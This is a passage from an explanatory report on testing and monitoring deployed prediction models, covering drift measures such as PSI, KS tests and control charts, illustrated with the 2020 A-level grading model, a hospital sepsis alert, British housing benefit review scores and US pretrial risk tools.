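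Nobody can now establish how many of the model's grades were wrong. The exams held that autumn don't provide a reliable check, because far fewer students took them than Ofqual had expected, and Ofqual set the grade boundaries to match the generous summer results. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but their relationship to most characteristics of students and schools had hardly changed. This is some evidence that teachers did not favour particular groups, but it doesn't show whether each student got the right grade.

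### Could Ofqual have done better?

At one school, half the chemistry students got an A or better in 2017–2019, but teachers predicted that 97.6% would in 2020. Accepting such predictions would have been unfair to students whose teachers had been stricter. Ministers had also told Ofqual to hold national standards steady. Ofqual had no exam papers to mark, and less than five months between the cancellation of exams and results day.

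Ofqual's report on outliers adds that very surprising exam results are common in ordinary years. In one study of A levels, 8.8% of results differed from the teachers' estimate by at least two grades. People accept such results because the student sat the exam. In 2020 students had no chance to show what they could do, and Ofqual later recognised that this made even a one-grade difference hard to accept.

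The Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted that the task was difficult and that teachers' grades were likely to be too high. In a letter written the day after results came out, it objected that the model treated rank orders as free of error, although teachers find it hardest to separate students in the middle of a class. It also doubted whether schools' results were stable enough from year to year for the model to rely on them so heavily. It suggested making more use of each student's own earlier results, and perhaps allowing national grades to rise somewhat further. Ofqual had considered and rejected grading students from their individual records. GCSE results correlate with A-level results at only about 0.57 to 0.71, and using them to grade individual students could have overturned the teachers' rank order.

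The society had raised these doubts since April and had offered two experts for Ofqual's technical advisory group. By its account, Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have stopped them from commenting on the final model for some years. The society asked for different terms and received no official reply. No other outside body was certain to step in, and the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said that regulating public bodies' operational use of models was not its role.

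At the society's request, the Office for Statistics Regulation later reviewed what had happened. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), covers all four UK nations, each of which used its own model and then abandoned the results. The office declined to judge whether any regulator had done well or badly, and thought it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model to win public confidence in this situation. But it also found limited agreement among statisticians on the method, and little human review of individual results before release. It thought the complaints about students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions could have been foreseen.

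Four different models failed in the same way, so a better formula probably would not have saved England's. A better test might have been more useful, because it could have helped ministers decide whether to use a model at all. If Ofqual had told them in May or June that perhaps one student in five would get a grade on the wrong side of an important boundary, they could have reconsidered what they were asking for while there was still time. They might have gone ahead anyway, because the alternative was grades well above those of any earlier year.

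### What to do before launch

Before using a model, an organisation can start by listing how the test differs from the intended use. For each input, the list should record who will supply it, when, and what they will know at the time. An input that contains information from after the decision makes the test too easy. Ofqual's rank orders had this fault, and so would diagnoses that doctors entered after the patient went home, if they were used to test a hospital model. The assumption register is a good place to keep the list, since most of the differences are also assumptions.

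The next step is to rehearse with real inputs from the people who will supply them once the model is in use. A rehearsal exposes ties, late entries, missing records and instructions that people misunderstand. If real inputs don't exist yet, the developer can add errors of a realistic size to the test data and see how quickly performance falls. Somebody should also read individual results, starting with the most extreme, because an average over 700,000 grades would not show that the best student in a class could not get an A*.

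A model can then run silently, processing live cases while staff work as before without seeing its output. Afterwards the deployer compares the output with what the staff decided and with what happened to the people concerned. One example is the trial with hidden scores that the hospital's register called for after a merger. Unlike a test on old records, silent running uses current cases and data feeds, and the model's mistakes do no harm because nobody acts on them.

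A silent run needs to be longer when the important cases are rarer. Suppose a model flags 5% of cases and about half of its flags are correct. After 400 cases it will have about 20 flags, and the 95% margin of error on its precision will be roughly 22 percentage points. After 2,000 cases and 100 flags, the margin shrinks to about 10 points. The deployer should decide in advance what result would stop the launch.

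Silent running cannot show how people will respond to the model, because they don't see its output. Staff may ignore its alerts or trust them too much, and applicants may change their behaviour once they learn what it rewards. If the model is good, some patients will also go without a useful warning during the trial. The organisation can then launch the model cautiously on one ward or in one office, where staff can see its output and overrule it.

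A silent run would have been less useful for the A-level model. Schools submitted their grades and rank orders in early June, which left about two months to calculate results and examine them privately, and the outlier analysis went some way towards this. But there would never be any exam results to compare them with. The only independent check was schools' knowledge of their own students, which the plan did not use until after results day.

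Outsiders should be able to inspect the method, the test and the list of differences while changes are still possible. Confidentiality can cover personal data and unreleased results while still letting reviewers publish their opinion of the model. Developers sometimes worry that people will exploit a published formula, and the UK's exam regulators feared that early details would influence teachers' grades. One solution is to publish the formula once the inputs are final, which in England would have allowed roughly two months of public criticism before results day.

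The appeal route also has to be ready before launch, with settled grounds, deadlines and remedies, and enough staff. If students had appealed against only a tenth of the lowered A-level grades, there would have been about 28,000 cases. Speed matters as much as capacity, because universities were deciding on places the day the grades came out. When a decision takes effect at once, a later correction may be of little use unless the deployer has arranged to keep the person's options open. The right remedy can also be unclear. If the model has turned a predicted A* into a B and the appeal succeeds, the right grade could be an A or an A*. Ofqual thought it should generally be the teachers' grade.

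Finally, the organisation needs a fallback in case it has to withdraw the model, and it should test that too. England's fallback was to take the higher of two uncertain grades. This pushes results up even if neither set of grades is too high on average, and in England one set already was.

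## Watching what goes in and what comes out

A deployer may wait a long time to learn whether a live model's predictions were right. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. In the meantime, the deployer can watch for changes in the data entering the model and in the scores or alerts coming out.

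### Format and completeness

The most basic checks test whether the records are intact. Software compares each record with a schema, which specifies the type and permitted range of every field, and flags errors such as an age of −1 or a word in a numeric field. According to Naveed and colleagues, the usual measures also include the percentage of missing values and the number of distinct categories in a field. These checks can detect that a software update has emptied a field, but not that a still-valid diagnosis code now covers different patients.

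Even these simple checks can produce more alarms than people will read. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an alert at Meta that notified an engineer whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature (one of a model's inputs) fell by more than 30%. So many of the notifications were false alarms that engineers silenced them. A few got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and eventually the engineers gave up on the method. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of features, some of which are almost always broken, and a model can often lose an unimportant one without predicting any worse.

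Meta still needed a working check, because it retrains its models every few hours or days on the latest data. If a fault in the app corrupts the features that describe sound, the next version of the model learns from the corrupted values. Its predictions then get worse again when somebody fixes the app.

### Two measures of how far the data have moved

To find out whether intact data have changed, a deployer compares them with data from a reference period. Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a feature or score into k categories, such as age bands. If q is a category's share of cases in the reference period and P is its share now, then

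PSI = Σ (P − q) ln(P/q),

with the sum taken over all the categories. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and every change adds to it. If half of a bank's applicants used to be under 40 and 70% are now, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17.

The usual thresholds for the PSI come from a textbook on credit scoring. Under them, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one, as reported in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Others, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, put the upper threshold at 0.2.

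These thresholds are the same regardless of the number of cases. When nothing has changed, random variation gives an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)/m, where k is the number of categories and m is the number of current cases. With ten categories, that is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0018 for 5,000. A PSI of 0.2 could therefore be noise at a small clinic but a clear sign of change at a large bank. The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period but not the other.

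The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, does allow for the number of cases. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the current and reference curves:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If the reference sample is very large, the customary threshold for D is about 1.36/√m, which D exceeds by chance only 5% of the time. The threshold is 0.068 for 400 cases and 0.0043 for 100,000.

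With a large sample, the KS test can therefore detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so an analyst would normally conclude that the population had changed, but the PSI is only 0.0001.

### Control charts

A control chart follows one measure over time and marks the range within which it normally varies. *Clinical AI* teams can use it, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, to separate common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific reason that somebody should look for. For a share, such as the proportion of patients who trigger an alert, the usual limits are

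p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the average share in the reference period and n is the number of patients in the current one. The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, that chance alone would produce. A stable process crosses a three-sigma limit about once in 370 points, or once in seven years on a weekly chart.

This kind of chart works best for large jumps. For smaller ones, *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* reports better results from charts that accumulate evidence, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. A CUSUM chart adds up each period's excess over the average, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero if the total turns negative. With common settings, it takes about ten points on average to detect a lasting rise of one sigma, compared with about 44 for a three-sigma chart.

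### The sepsis alert in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of developing sepsis within six hours. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, using an alert threshold of 6 and allowing one alert per patient per day. They lined the hospitals up by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case, then compared the week beginning three weeks before that date with the week beginning three weeks after it. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

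With only two categories, alert and no alert, the PSI for this change is

(0.21 − 0.09) ln(0.21/0.09) + (0.79 − 0.91) ln(0.79/0.91) ≈ 0.12.

A deployer using the usual thresholds would have recorded a small change. The following table uses the exact weekly counts. Its reference period is the eight weeks before the first case, when the average share was 9.03%.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with alert | PSI | Upper three-sigma limit |
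|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 0.000 | 9.9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 0.003 | 10.0% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 0.04 | 10.1% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 0.11 | 10.1% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 0.15 | 10.1% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 0.15 | 10.1% |

The control chart signals in the week beginning on day 7, within two weeks of the first case. The PSI never gets near 0.25, which it would have reached only if about 28% of patients had triggered alerts. It misses the change mostly because its threshold is fixed. With this many patients, chance alone would push a two-category PSI above 0.0005 in only about one week in 20, so even the second week's 0.003 is far outside normal variation. Using only two categories also discards information. A PSI calculated from the full range of scores could not have been lower, and might have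 passed 0.25.

The control limits in the table are slightly too narrow, because the weekly shares varied more before the pandemic than the formula predicts. Based on their actual spread, the upper limit would be 10.3%, which the second week's 10.6% still exceeds. The choice of measure matters more. In that week the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than usual, and the share rose only because there were fewer patients. A chart of total alerts would have signalled one or two weeks later.

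No hospital could have drawn this chart at the time, since it pools 24 hospitals whose first cases came on different dates. An average hospital in the study had about 420 patients before the pandemic. With a twenty-fourth of the pooled numbers, the upper limit on its own chart would have been 13.6% in the second week and 14.1% in the third. The signal would have come in the third week, and only narrowly. A hospital a quarter of that size would probably not have had a signal until the fourth. Wong and colleagues also found that smaller hospitals varied more in how their alert rates changed, so some would have seen no clear signal. The PSI would have been about the same at any size, apart from noise, because its formula does not include the number of patients.

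Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* says that the nurses found the number "untenable". They presumably began complaining some days before the pause, so at an average hospital a weekly chart might not have signalled the change much sooner than the nurses did. The chart would still have shown how large the increase was and when it started.

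### Two explanations for the same rise

The increase alone does not show that the model had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes the alerts as spurious and says the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because a feverish patient who once would probably have had bacterial sepsis might now have COVID-19 instead.

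Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, leaving patients who were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share had alerts. If so, the model might have been working as well as before on a different mix of patients, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. The two papers share an author, who headed the Michigan committee responsible for the model, so they do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

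Based on the table, the cancellations could explain at most five of the 11 percentage points. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients missing by the fourth week would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14.4%. The additional 410 daily alerts must have come from newly admitted patients, from existing patients getting sicker, or from the model responding differently to COVID-19.

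Evidence from another hospital fits both readings. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict deaths around the time of surgery at a hospital in Munich. In the first wave, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases, and more patients had severe illnesses. One model's AUROC (its ability to rank patients by risk) fell from 0.951 to 0.914, but only 22 patients died in that period, so the fall could be due to chance.

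To tell these explanations apart, the hospitals would have needed to compare alerts with confirmed sepsis before and during the pandemic. The share of alerts that proved correct should have stayed about the same or risen if patients were simply sicker, but fallen if fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis. A chart adjusted for patients' characteristics could have given an earlier hint. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, for monitoring chest X-ray software, though its researchers acknowledge that other differences between patients may remain.

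There was also a case for pausing the alerts even if they were accurate. Staff had limited time, and Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so the response might not suit patients with COVID-19.

### Choosing the reference period

A drift alarm means that current data differ from data from a reference period, so its meaning depends on which period the deployer chose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested a detector on 45 fault-free batches of data, 15 from each of three levels of demand, and the detector raised an alarm on 29 of them (64%). The researchers argue that these should not be counted as false alarms, because the reference data came from a single level of demand and the detector was correctly reporting a different one. An engineer using the detector to look for faults would still have had 29 alarms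 to investigate.

A fixed reference also goes out of date. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans that the American lender Lending Club made in 2008, then compared each later year's loans with them. The study covered 1.37 million loans. The PSI for the model's inputs was already 0.51 in 2009 and stayed above 0.25 through 2018. From 2011 the combined alarm was at its highest level, "critical". When Solozobov corrupted three of the inputs with large random errors, the alarm level for 2013 did not change.

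The alternative is a rolling reference, such as the average of the previous seven days plus or minus a few standard deviations. It adapts to lasting changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis alerts rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. Each week's share would be only 0.4 points above the average of the previous seven weeks, well within normal variation, but after a year the share would have risen from 9% to about 14%. A deployer can avoid this by keeping two charts, one with a rolling reference to catch sudden faults and one with a fixed reference that changes only after somebody reviews the model.

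Data with weekly or seasonal patterns needs to be compared with data from similar periods. Shankar and colleagues compare a Monday's data with summaries of each recent day separately, since a comparison with Sunday alone would raise an alarm every week. They also mention that unusual behaviour is expected during shopping events such as Black Friday.

The length of the recent period being compared also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, because averaging over so long a period hid a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. They detected that shift when they used a 14-day window that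 moved forward one day at a time.

Finally, the deployer has to keep the data. One site in the X-ray study deleted its monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers tried to extract them, so they could not repeat the analysis.

### What detectors miss

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset on adults' incomes. On days without drift, each batch came from the same data as the reference. In other runs, ages rose gradually over ten days by 5 to 20 years. Singh tried PSI, the KS test and three methods that compare all the features together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) measure the distance between two sets of data, and adversarial validation trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. The detection figures below are for batches of 200.

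| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The PSI results fit the earlier calculation that, with ten categories and only 50 cases, noise alone brings the index close to the threshold of 0.2 that Singh used. With its default settings, MMD never detected the 20-year increase in people's ages. The KS test looks best, but its false-alarm figures are suspiciously low. Even a single test with a 5% threshold should give a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30, and the data had 14 features.

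Tests on small batches also miss real differences. *AEGIS*, which describes a system for overseeing medical AI, applied KS tests to 34 features to compare batches from the reference hospital with batches from another hospital. The tests raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the reference hospital. They detected the other hospital more often as batch size increased, reaching 100% at 500 patients.

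More data would not help detect pure concept drift. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the Lending Club loans, so that many borrowers who had repaid now counted as defaulters and vice versa. Every monitoring measure stayed exactly the same, because the inputs and predictions had not changed.

A deployer can look for this kind of weakness before launch. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry. They strengthened or weakened particular relationships in the simulated data in steps to find how much change a model could withstand before its performance fell below a chosen limit. The method exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not show.

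### Harmless changes

Detectors also respond to changes that do no harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, using two public models that detect disease in chest X-rays. Such a model turns an image into a long list of numbers and then calculates its predictions from them. The researchers altered these numbers in six ways that mathematically could not affect the predictions. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

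Badea and colleagues then made 30 altered versions of the images, using blur, noise, rotation and other effects. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The size of the shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to whether the probabilities had become less accurate. Signals from the internal monitor predicted this loss of accuracy no better than assuming average damage every time. But they were the best guide to how much worse the models had become at ranking images, so watching outputs alone is not enough either. Both models had failed the minimum accuracy standard set beforehand, so the study is a better test of monitors than of X-ray software.

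In real deployments, too, data can change without harming a model's performance. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) found statistically significant drift in the inputs and predictions of models at IBM, while the models' performance stayed stable. Two Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, which the clinicians' checklist gives as an example of a risky change, but Subasri and colleagues detected no shift from it. They did detect one at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed, and the model then became worse at predicting deaths among patients with respiratory disease. A deployer could easily have expected the switch to a new test to cause a shift and the change in test numbers to cause none.

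Some newer methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, generate many versions of a model, all consistent with its training data. They record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original on familiar cases, and raise an alarm if that rate is unusually high on new cases. If the new cases look different but the training data still determine the answers, the versions agree and there is no alarm. The method had few false alarms in their tests. It uses only inputs, so it would miss a change in the correct answer for the same inputs.

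### Many features, many alarms

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a deployer tests k independent features and each test has a false-alarm rate of α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 5%, this is 51% for 14 features and 83% for 34. With 10,000 features, the deployer would get about 500 false alarms on average each time the tests run.

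The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For 34 features, the threshold for each falls from 5% to about 0.15%, and the chance of any false alarm returns to about 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive, so the deployer needs about twice as many cases to detect the same shift in one feature as reliably as before. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in the income experiment, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, so they are not evidence for or against this claim.

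Deployers can also run fewer tests. Shankar and colleagues group features that tend to move together and monitor each group, recording which features it contains so that an engineer can find the broken feature. On data from Instagram, this roughly doubled the share of correct alarms compared with an earlier method.

Another option is to wait for several similar alerts before concluding that the inputs have drifted. One laboratory uses a neural network to help find leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* reports that 26 of the laboratory's 874 samples triggered an input alert in six months. Staff treat alerts as drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction, which never happened. On investigation, they found that most of the alerts came from unusual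 individual samples. The rule kept staff from mistaking these for drift, but a laboratory that handles only a few samples a day could miss a real change if it used the same rule.

False alarms do more damage if the system responds to them automatically. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models* (2026) tested models that start learning from scratch whenever a detector reports drift. Frequent false alarms made predictions worse in nearly all the experiments, especially when the real drift was mild, because the models kept discarding knowledge that was still useful.

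A correct alarm can also lead to a bad update. Andonov and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on pre-pandemic data with one also trained on data from the first wave of COVID-19. In the months after that wave, the older network had an AUROC of 0.907 and the updated one had 0.747. The estimates are imprecise, but the researchers advise against retraining too early, because the change may be temporary.

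## Comparing predictions with what later happened

The direct way to check whether a model has become less accurate is to compare its predictions with outcome data. This is difficult because some common measures of accuracy barely change when a model becomes much less useful, and outcome data are often late or incomplete.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If a model catches a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and the base rate is b, then

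precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a fraud model catches 80% of fraudulent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases at two base rates, with the model unchanged.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct flags** | 160 | 40 |
| **Wrong flags** | 80 | 95 |
| **True cases missed** | 40 | 10 |
| **Precision** | 67% | 30% |
| **Accuracy** | 88% | 89.5% |
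| **AUROC** | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The share of flags that are correct has fallen from two in three to fewer than one in three. Yet accuracy, the share of all cases the model classifies correctly, has risen slightly, because there are more innocent cases and the model clears most of them. At a 5% base rate, a model that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

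AUROC doesn't change either, because it measures only ranking, and in this example both kinds of case look the same as before. But if the model gives each flagged case a probability of 67%, as it learned to do when the base rate was 20%, it is no longer calibrated, because that figure is now more than double the correct one.

To check calibration, an analyst groups past cases by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. If only the base rate has changed, the analyst can correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. For example, if the base rate fell from 20% to 5%, a prediction of 67%, or odds of 2, becomes 2 × (5/95) ÷ (20/80) = 0.42, which is a probability of 30%.

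How much inaccurate probabilities matter depends on what people do with the model's output. An office that can investigate only 200 claims a month, and picks the 200 riskiest, needs a good ranking but can tolerate inaccurate probabilities. A judge deciding whether somebody is too dangerous to release needs to know how large the risk is.

Ranking can get worse as well. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. They measured ranking and calibration separately. For sepsis, the old model's AUROC on the 2017–2019 patients was 0.09 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model would miss about one more sepsis case than when it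 was new. The comparison with a newly trained model is worth copying, because a fall in AUROC alone might only mean that the later patients were harder to predict.

### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Councils administer it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) funds them to look for claims that have become wrong. Each month a DWP model scores every claim by the probability that the claimant's circumstances have changed, using characteristics such as age, gender, tenancy and number of dependants. DWP marks the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country, and council staff review them.

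In 2019, 16 councils tested this on high-risk and medium-risk claims. DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to council staff, reports that reviews changed the claimant's entitlement in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk ones. DWP took this as evidence that the model was a good predictor and extended the scheme nationally. The pandemic delayed the national start until October 2020.

The live results were much lower. Councils completed 88,800 reviews in the first six months, and 34% of them changed the entitlement, according to DWP's *A4/2023* (2023). In 2021–22 the share was 37% of 177,000 reviews. In both periods 9% of reviews found that the claimant had been getting too little, so some correct flags benefited the claimant.

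Most people heard about this in June 2024, when The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained through a freedom of information request: 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. DWP's own figures have the first two the other way round. DWP had already included the first two years' results in its circular, but few people outside council benefit offices would have read it. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) put the cost of the fruitless checks at about £4.4 million.

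DWP told The Guardian that it could not comment before the general election, but its circulars give some idea of its view. DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) concludes, after an analysis of the return on investment, that the scheme had overall "delivered as intended" in its first year. In *A5/2024* (2024), the department still called the model a good predictor.

In 2021–22 the reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent, but this is weak evidence that the model was choosing claims well. If the average saving per changed claim had stayed the same, the reviews would have broken even with only about 14% of them changing anything (the actual rate of 37% divided by 2.71). Reviews with the 22% success rate of the pilot's medium-risk group would therefore also have saved more than they cost. The savings DWP listed also leave out the burden on claimants whose payments were right all along.

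A few hundred completed reviews would have made it obvious to DWP that the live scheme was falling short of the pilot. If the true share of reviews that changed something had still been 64%, a random sample of 100 would have given a result between about 55% and 73% in 19 cases out of 20. It would have been useful for DWP to agree before launch to re-examine the model if fewer than half of the first 1,000 reviews changed anything.

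### Why the pilot's result did not last

The pandemic may explain part of the fall in the success rate. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of questions and answers about a related measure of councils' performance, explains that claimants were having fewer of the changes that usually reduce their benefit, such as an increase in working hours. But if this had been the main cause, the success rate should have recovered as the economy did, and in 2022–23 it was still 37%.

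Which councils took part doesn't explain much about the success rate either. Participation was voluntary for the first two years, when 267 and then 239 councils joined, and compulsory from the third. The success rate hardly changed when the rest joined.

The caseload was also shrinking as working-age claimants moved to a newer benefit, Universal Credit. By DWP's figures, it fell from 3.45 million in August 2019 to 3.05 million a year later, while the number of claims marked for review stayed at 400,000. The marked claims therefore rose from 11.6% of the caseload to 13.1%, and councils had to go further down the list. If the original 11.6% had still needed changes at the pilot's rate of 64%, and the additional claims at the medium-risk rate of 22%, the average would have dropped to 59%. If none of the additional claims had needed a change, it would have been 56%. The size of the caseload therefore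 explains only a small part of the first year's fall, though the mix of people in it may have mattered more.

The reviews probably changed too. In the 2020 circular, a full review required claimants to supply all their details again. By the relaunch that autumn, DWP's *Appendix A* on the review scheme required councils only to look at the existing evidence and any fresher information they could find. A lighter review will miss some changes. But DWP also let councils count a review as successful if they ended a claim because the claimant had not replied, so the 34–37% may include some people who were entitled to the money.

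The model predicts changes in circumstances, while the reviews are meant to find changes that nobody has reported. For example, claims from people in supported accommodation are two to three times as likely to end as other claims, and they get high scores. But many councils have arrangements with the accommodation providers and hear about changes anyway. A review can therefore find nothing even when the model correctly predicts a change.

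Published totals can't distinguish the effect of lighter reviews from that of an unrepresentative pilot or a changed mix of claimants. DWP could partly separate these explanations by comparing the 16 pilot councils' live results with those of the other councils. If the pilot councils still had a much higher success rate, the pilot was probably unrepresentative.

The most useful missing figure is the live success rate for medium-risk claims. A drop from 64% to 37% cuts the odds of a change to about a third. If the odds for medium-risk claims fell by the same factor, their success rate would have gone from 22% to about 9%, and the model would still have been ranking claims as well as before, with reviews finding fewer changes across the caseload. If medium-risk reviews were still finding changes 22% of the time, the model's ranking had got worse.

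DWP's *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025) no longer requires councils to follow the order of the risk scores, because most of the remaining standard claims come from pensioners. Instead, DWP is paying for about 368,000 reviews, enough to cover every standard pension-age claim apart from one small category. Since the monthly file still contains a score for each claim, the results could show how well the model ranks this whole group, including the claims it rates as safe.

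### Predictions from before a reform

Many US judges use a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to release before trial. Researchers built it for the funder Arnold Ventures from nearly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted the tool in 2015, though none of those cases came from there. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared the tool's training documents with what happened to people the county released between October 2017 and December 2018. In the training data, 55% of people with the highest score for new crime were rearrested before trial, while Cook County prosecutors charged 24% of people with that score with a new offence. Among people flagged as a risk for violence, the figures were 7% and about 1%.

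The flag for violence may still have been somewhat informative, since the rate among people without it was about 0.5%. A judge would have been roughly right to trust the ranking but would have greatly overestimated the danger by trusting the 7% figure. More than half of the high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended.

A reform can make a tool's predictions out of date. Logan Koepke and David Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for estimates of risk that are based on data from before a reform but still used after it. Suppose 20% of a group used to miss their court dates, and the court then starts sending reminders by text message. Studies have found that reminders can cut missed dates by as much as a quarter, which would bring the true figure down to 15%. A tool built on the old records would still predict 20%, and judges might detain people for a risk that the court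 had already reduced. Cook County had itself made a large reform in 2017, when its chief judge ordered judges to impose the least restrictive conditions they could.

It isn't clear how much of the county's gap comes from that reform. The tool may never have fitted Cook County, and a charge is a narrower outcome than an arrest. The released defendants were also a selected group, because judges presumably detained the ones who worried them most. The Appeal quotes a New Jersey court official who attributes part of the variation between places to this selection. New Jersey releases 96% of defendants, and 14% of its highest-risk group were rearrested for violent crimes. But release rates can't explain all of the variation, because Kentucky releases 69% of defendants, compared with Cook County's 84%, and its rate for people flagged for violence was still higher than Cook County's, at 3%.

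Risk can also fall from one generation to the next without any court reform. In a Chicago study, *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Sampson and colleagues trained models to predict whether the police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24. Models trained on people born in the 1980s predicted too many arrests for people born in the 1990s. This happened within every racial group, whatever type of model or set of predictors the researchers used. This is concept drift, because people with the same recorded characteristics had become less likely to be arrested. A check on fairness between racial groups could easily miss the error, since it affects all of them.

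Organisations that have outcome data don't always use them. Kentucky's court system was still teaching staff that people flagged for violence were 17 times as likely to commit it, even though a study of its own defendants had found rates of 3% among flagged people and 1% among defendants overall. After The Appeal asked about the discrepancy, a spokesperson called the "17 times" figure a mistake. Cook County does better in one respect, because it sends judges quarterly reports on how many of the people they released later faced new charges, along with those people's scores.

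### When outcomes arrive late

Housing benefit reviews, like loans, take time to produce a result. DWP keeps updating its results for three months after the year ends so that councils can record the outcomes of reviews still under way (*LA Welfare Direct 12/2025 lite*, 2025).

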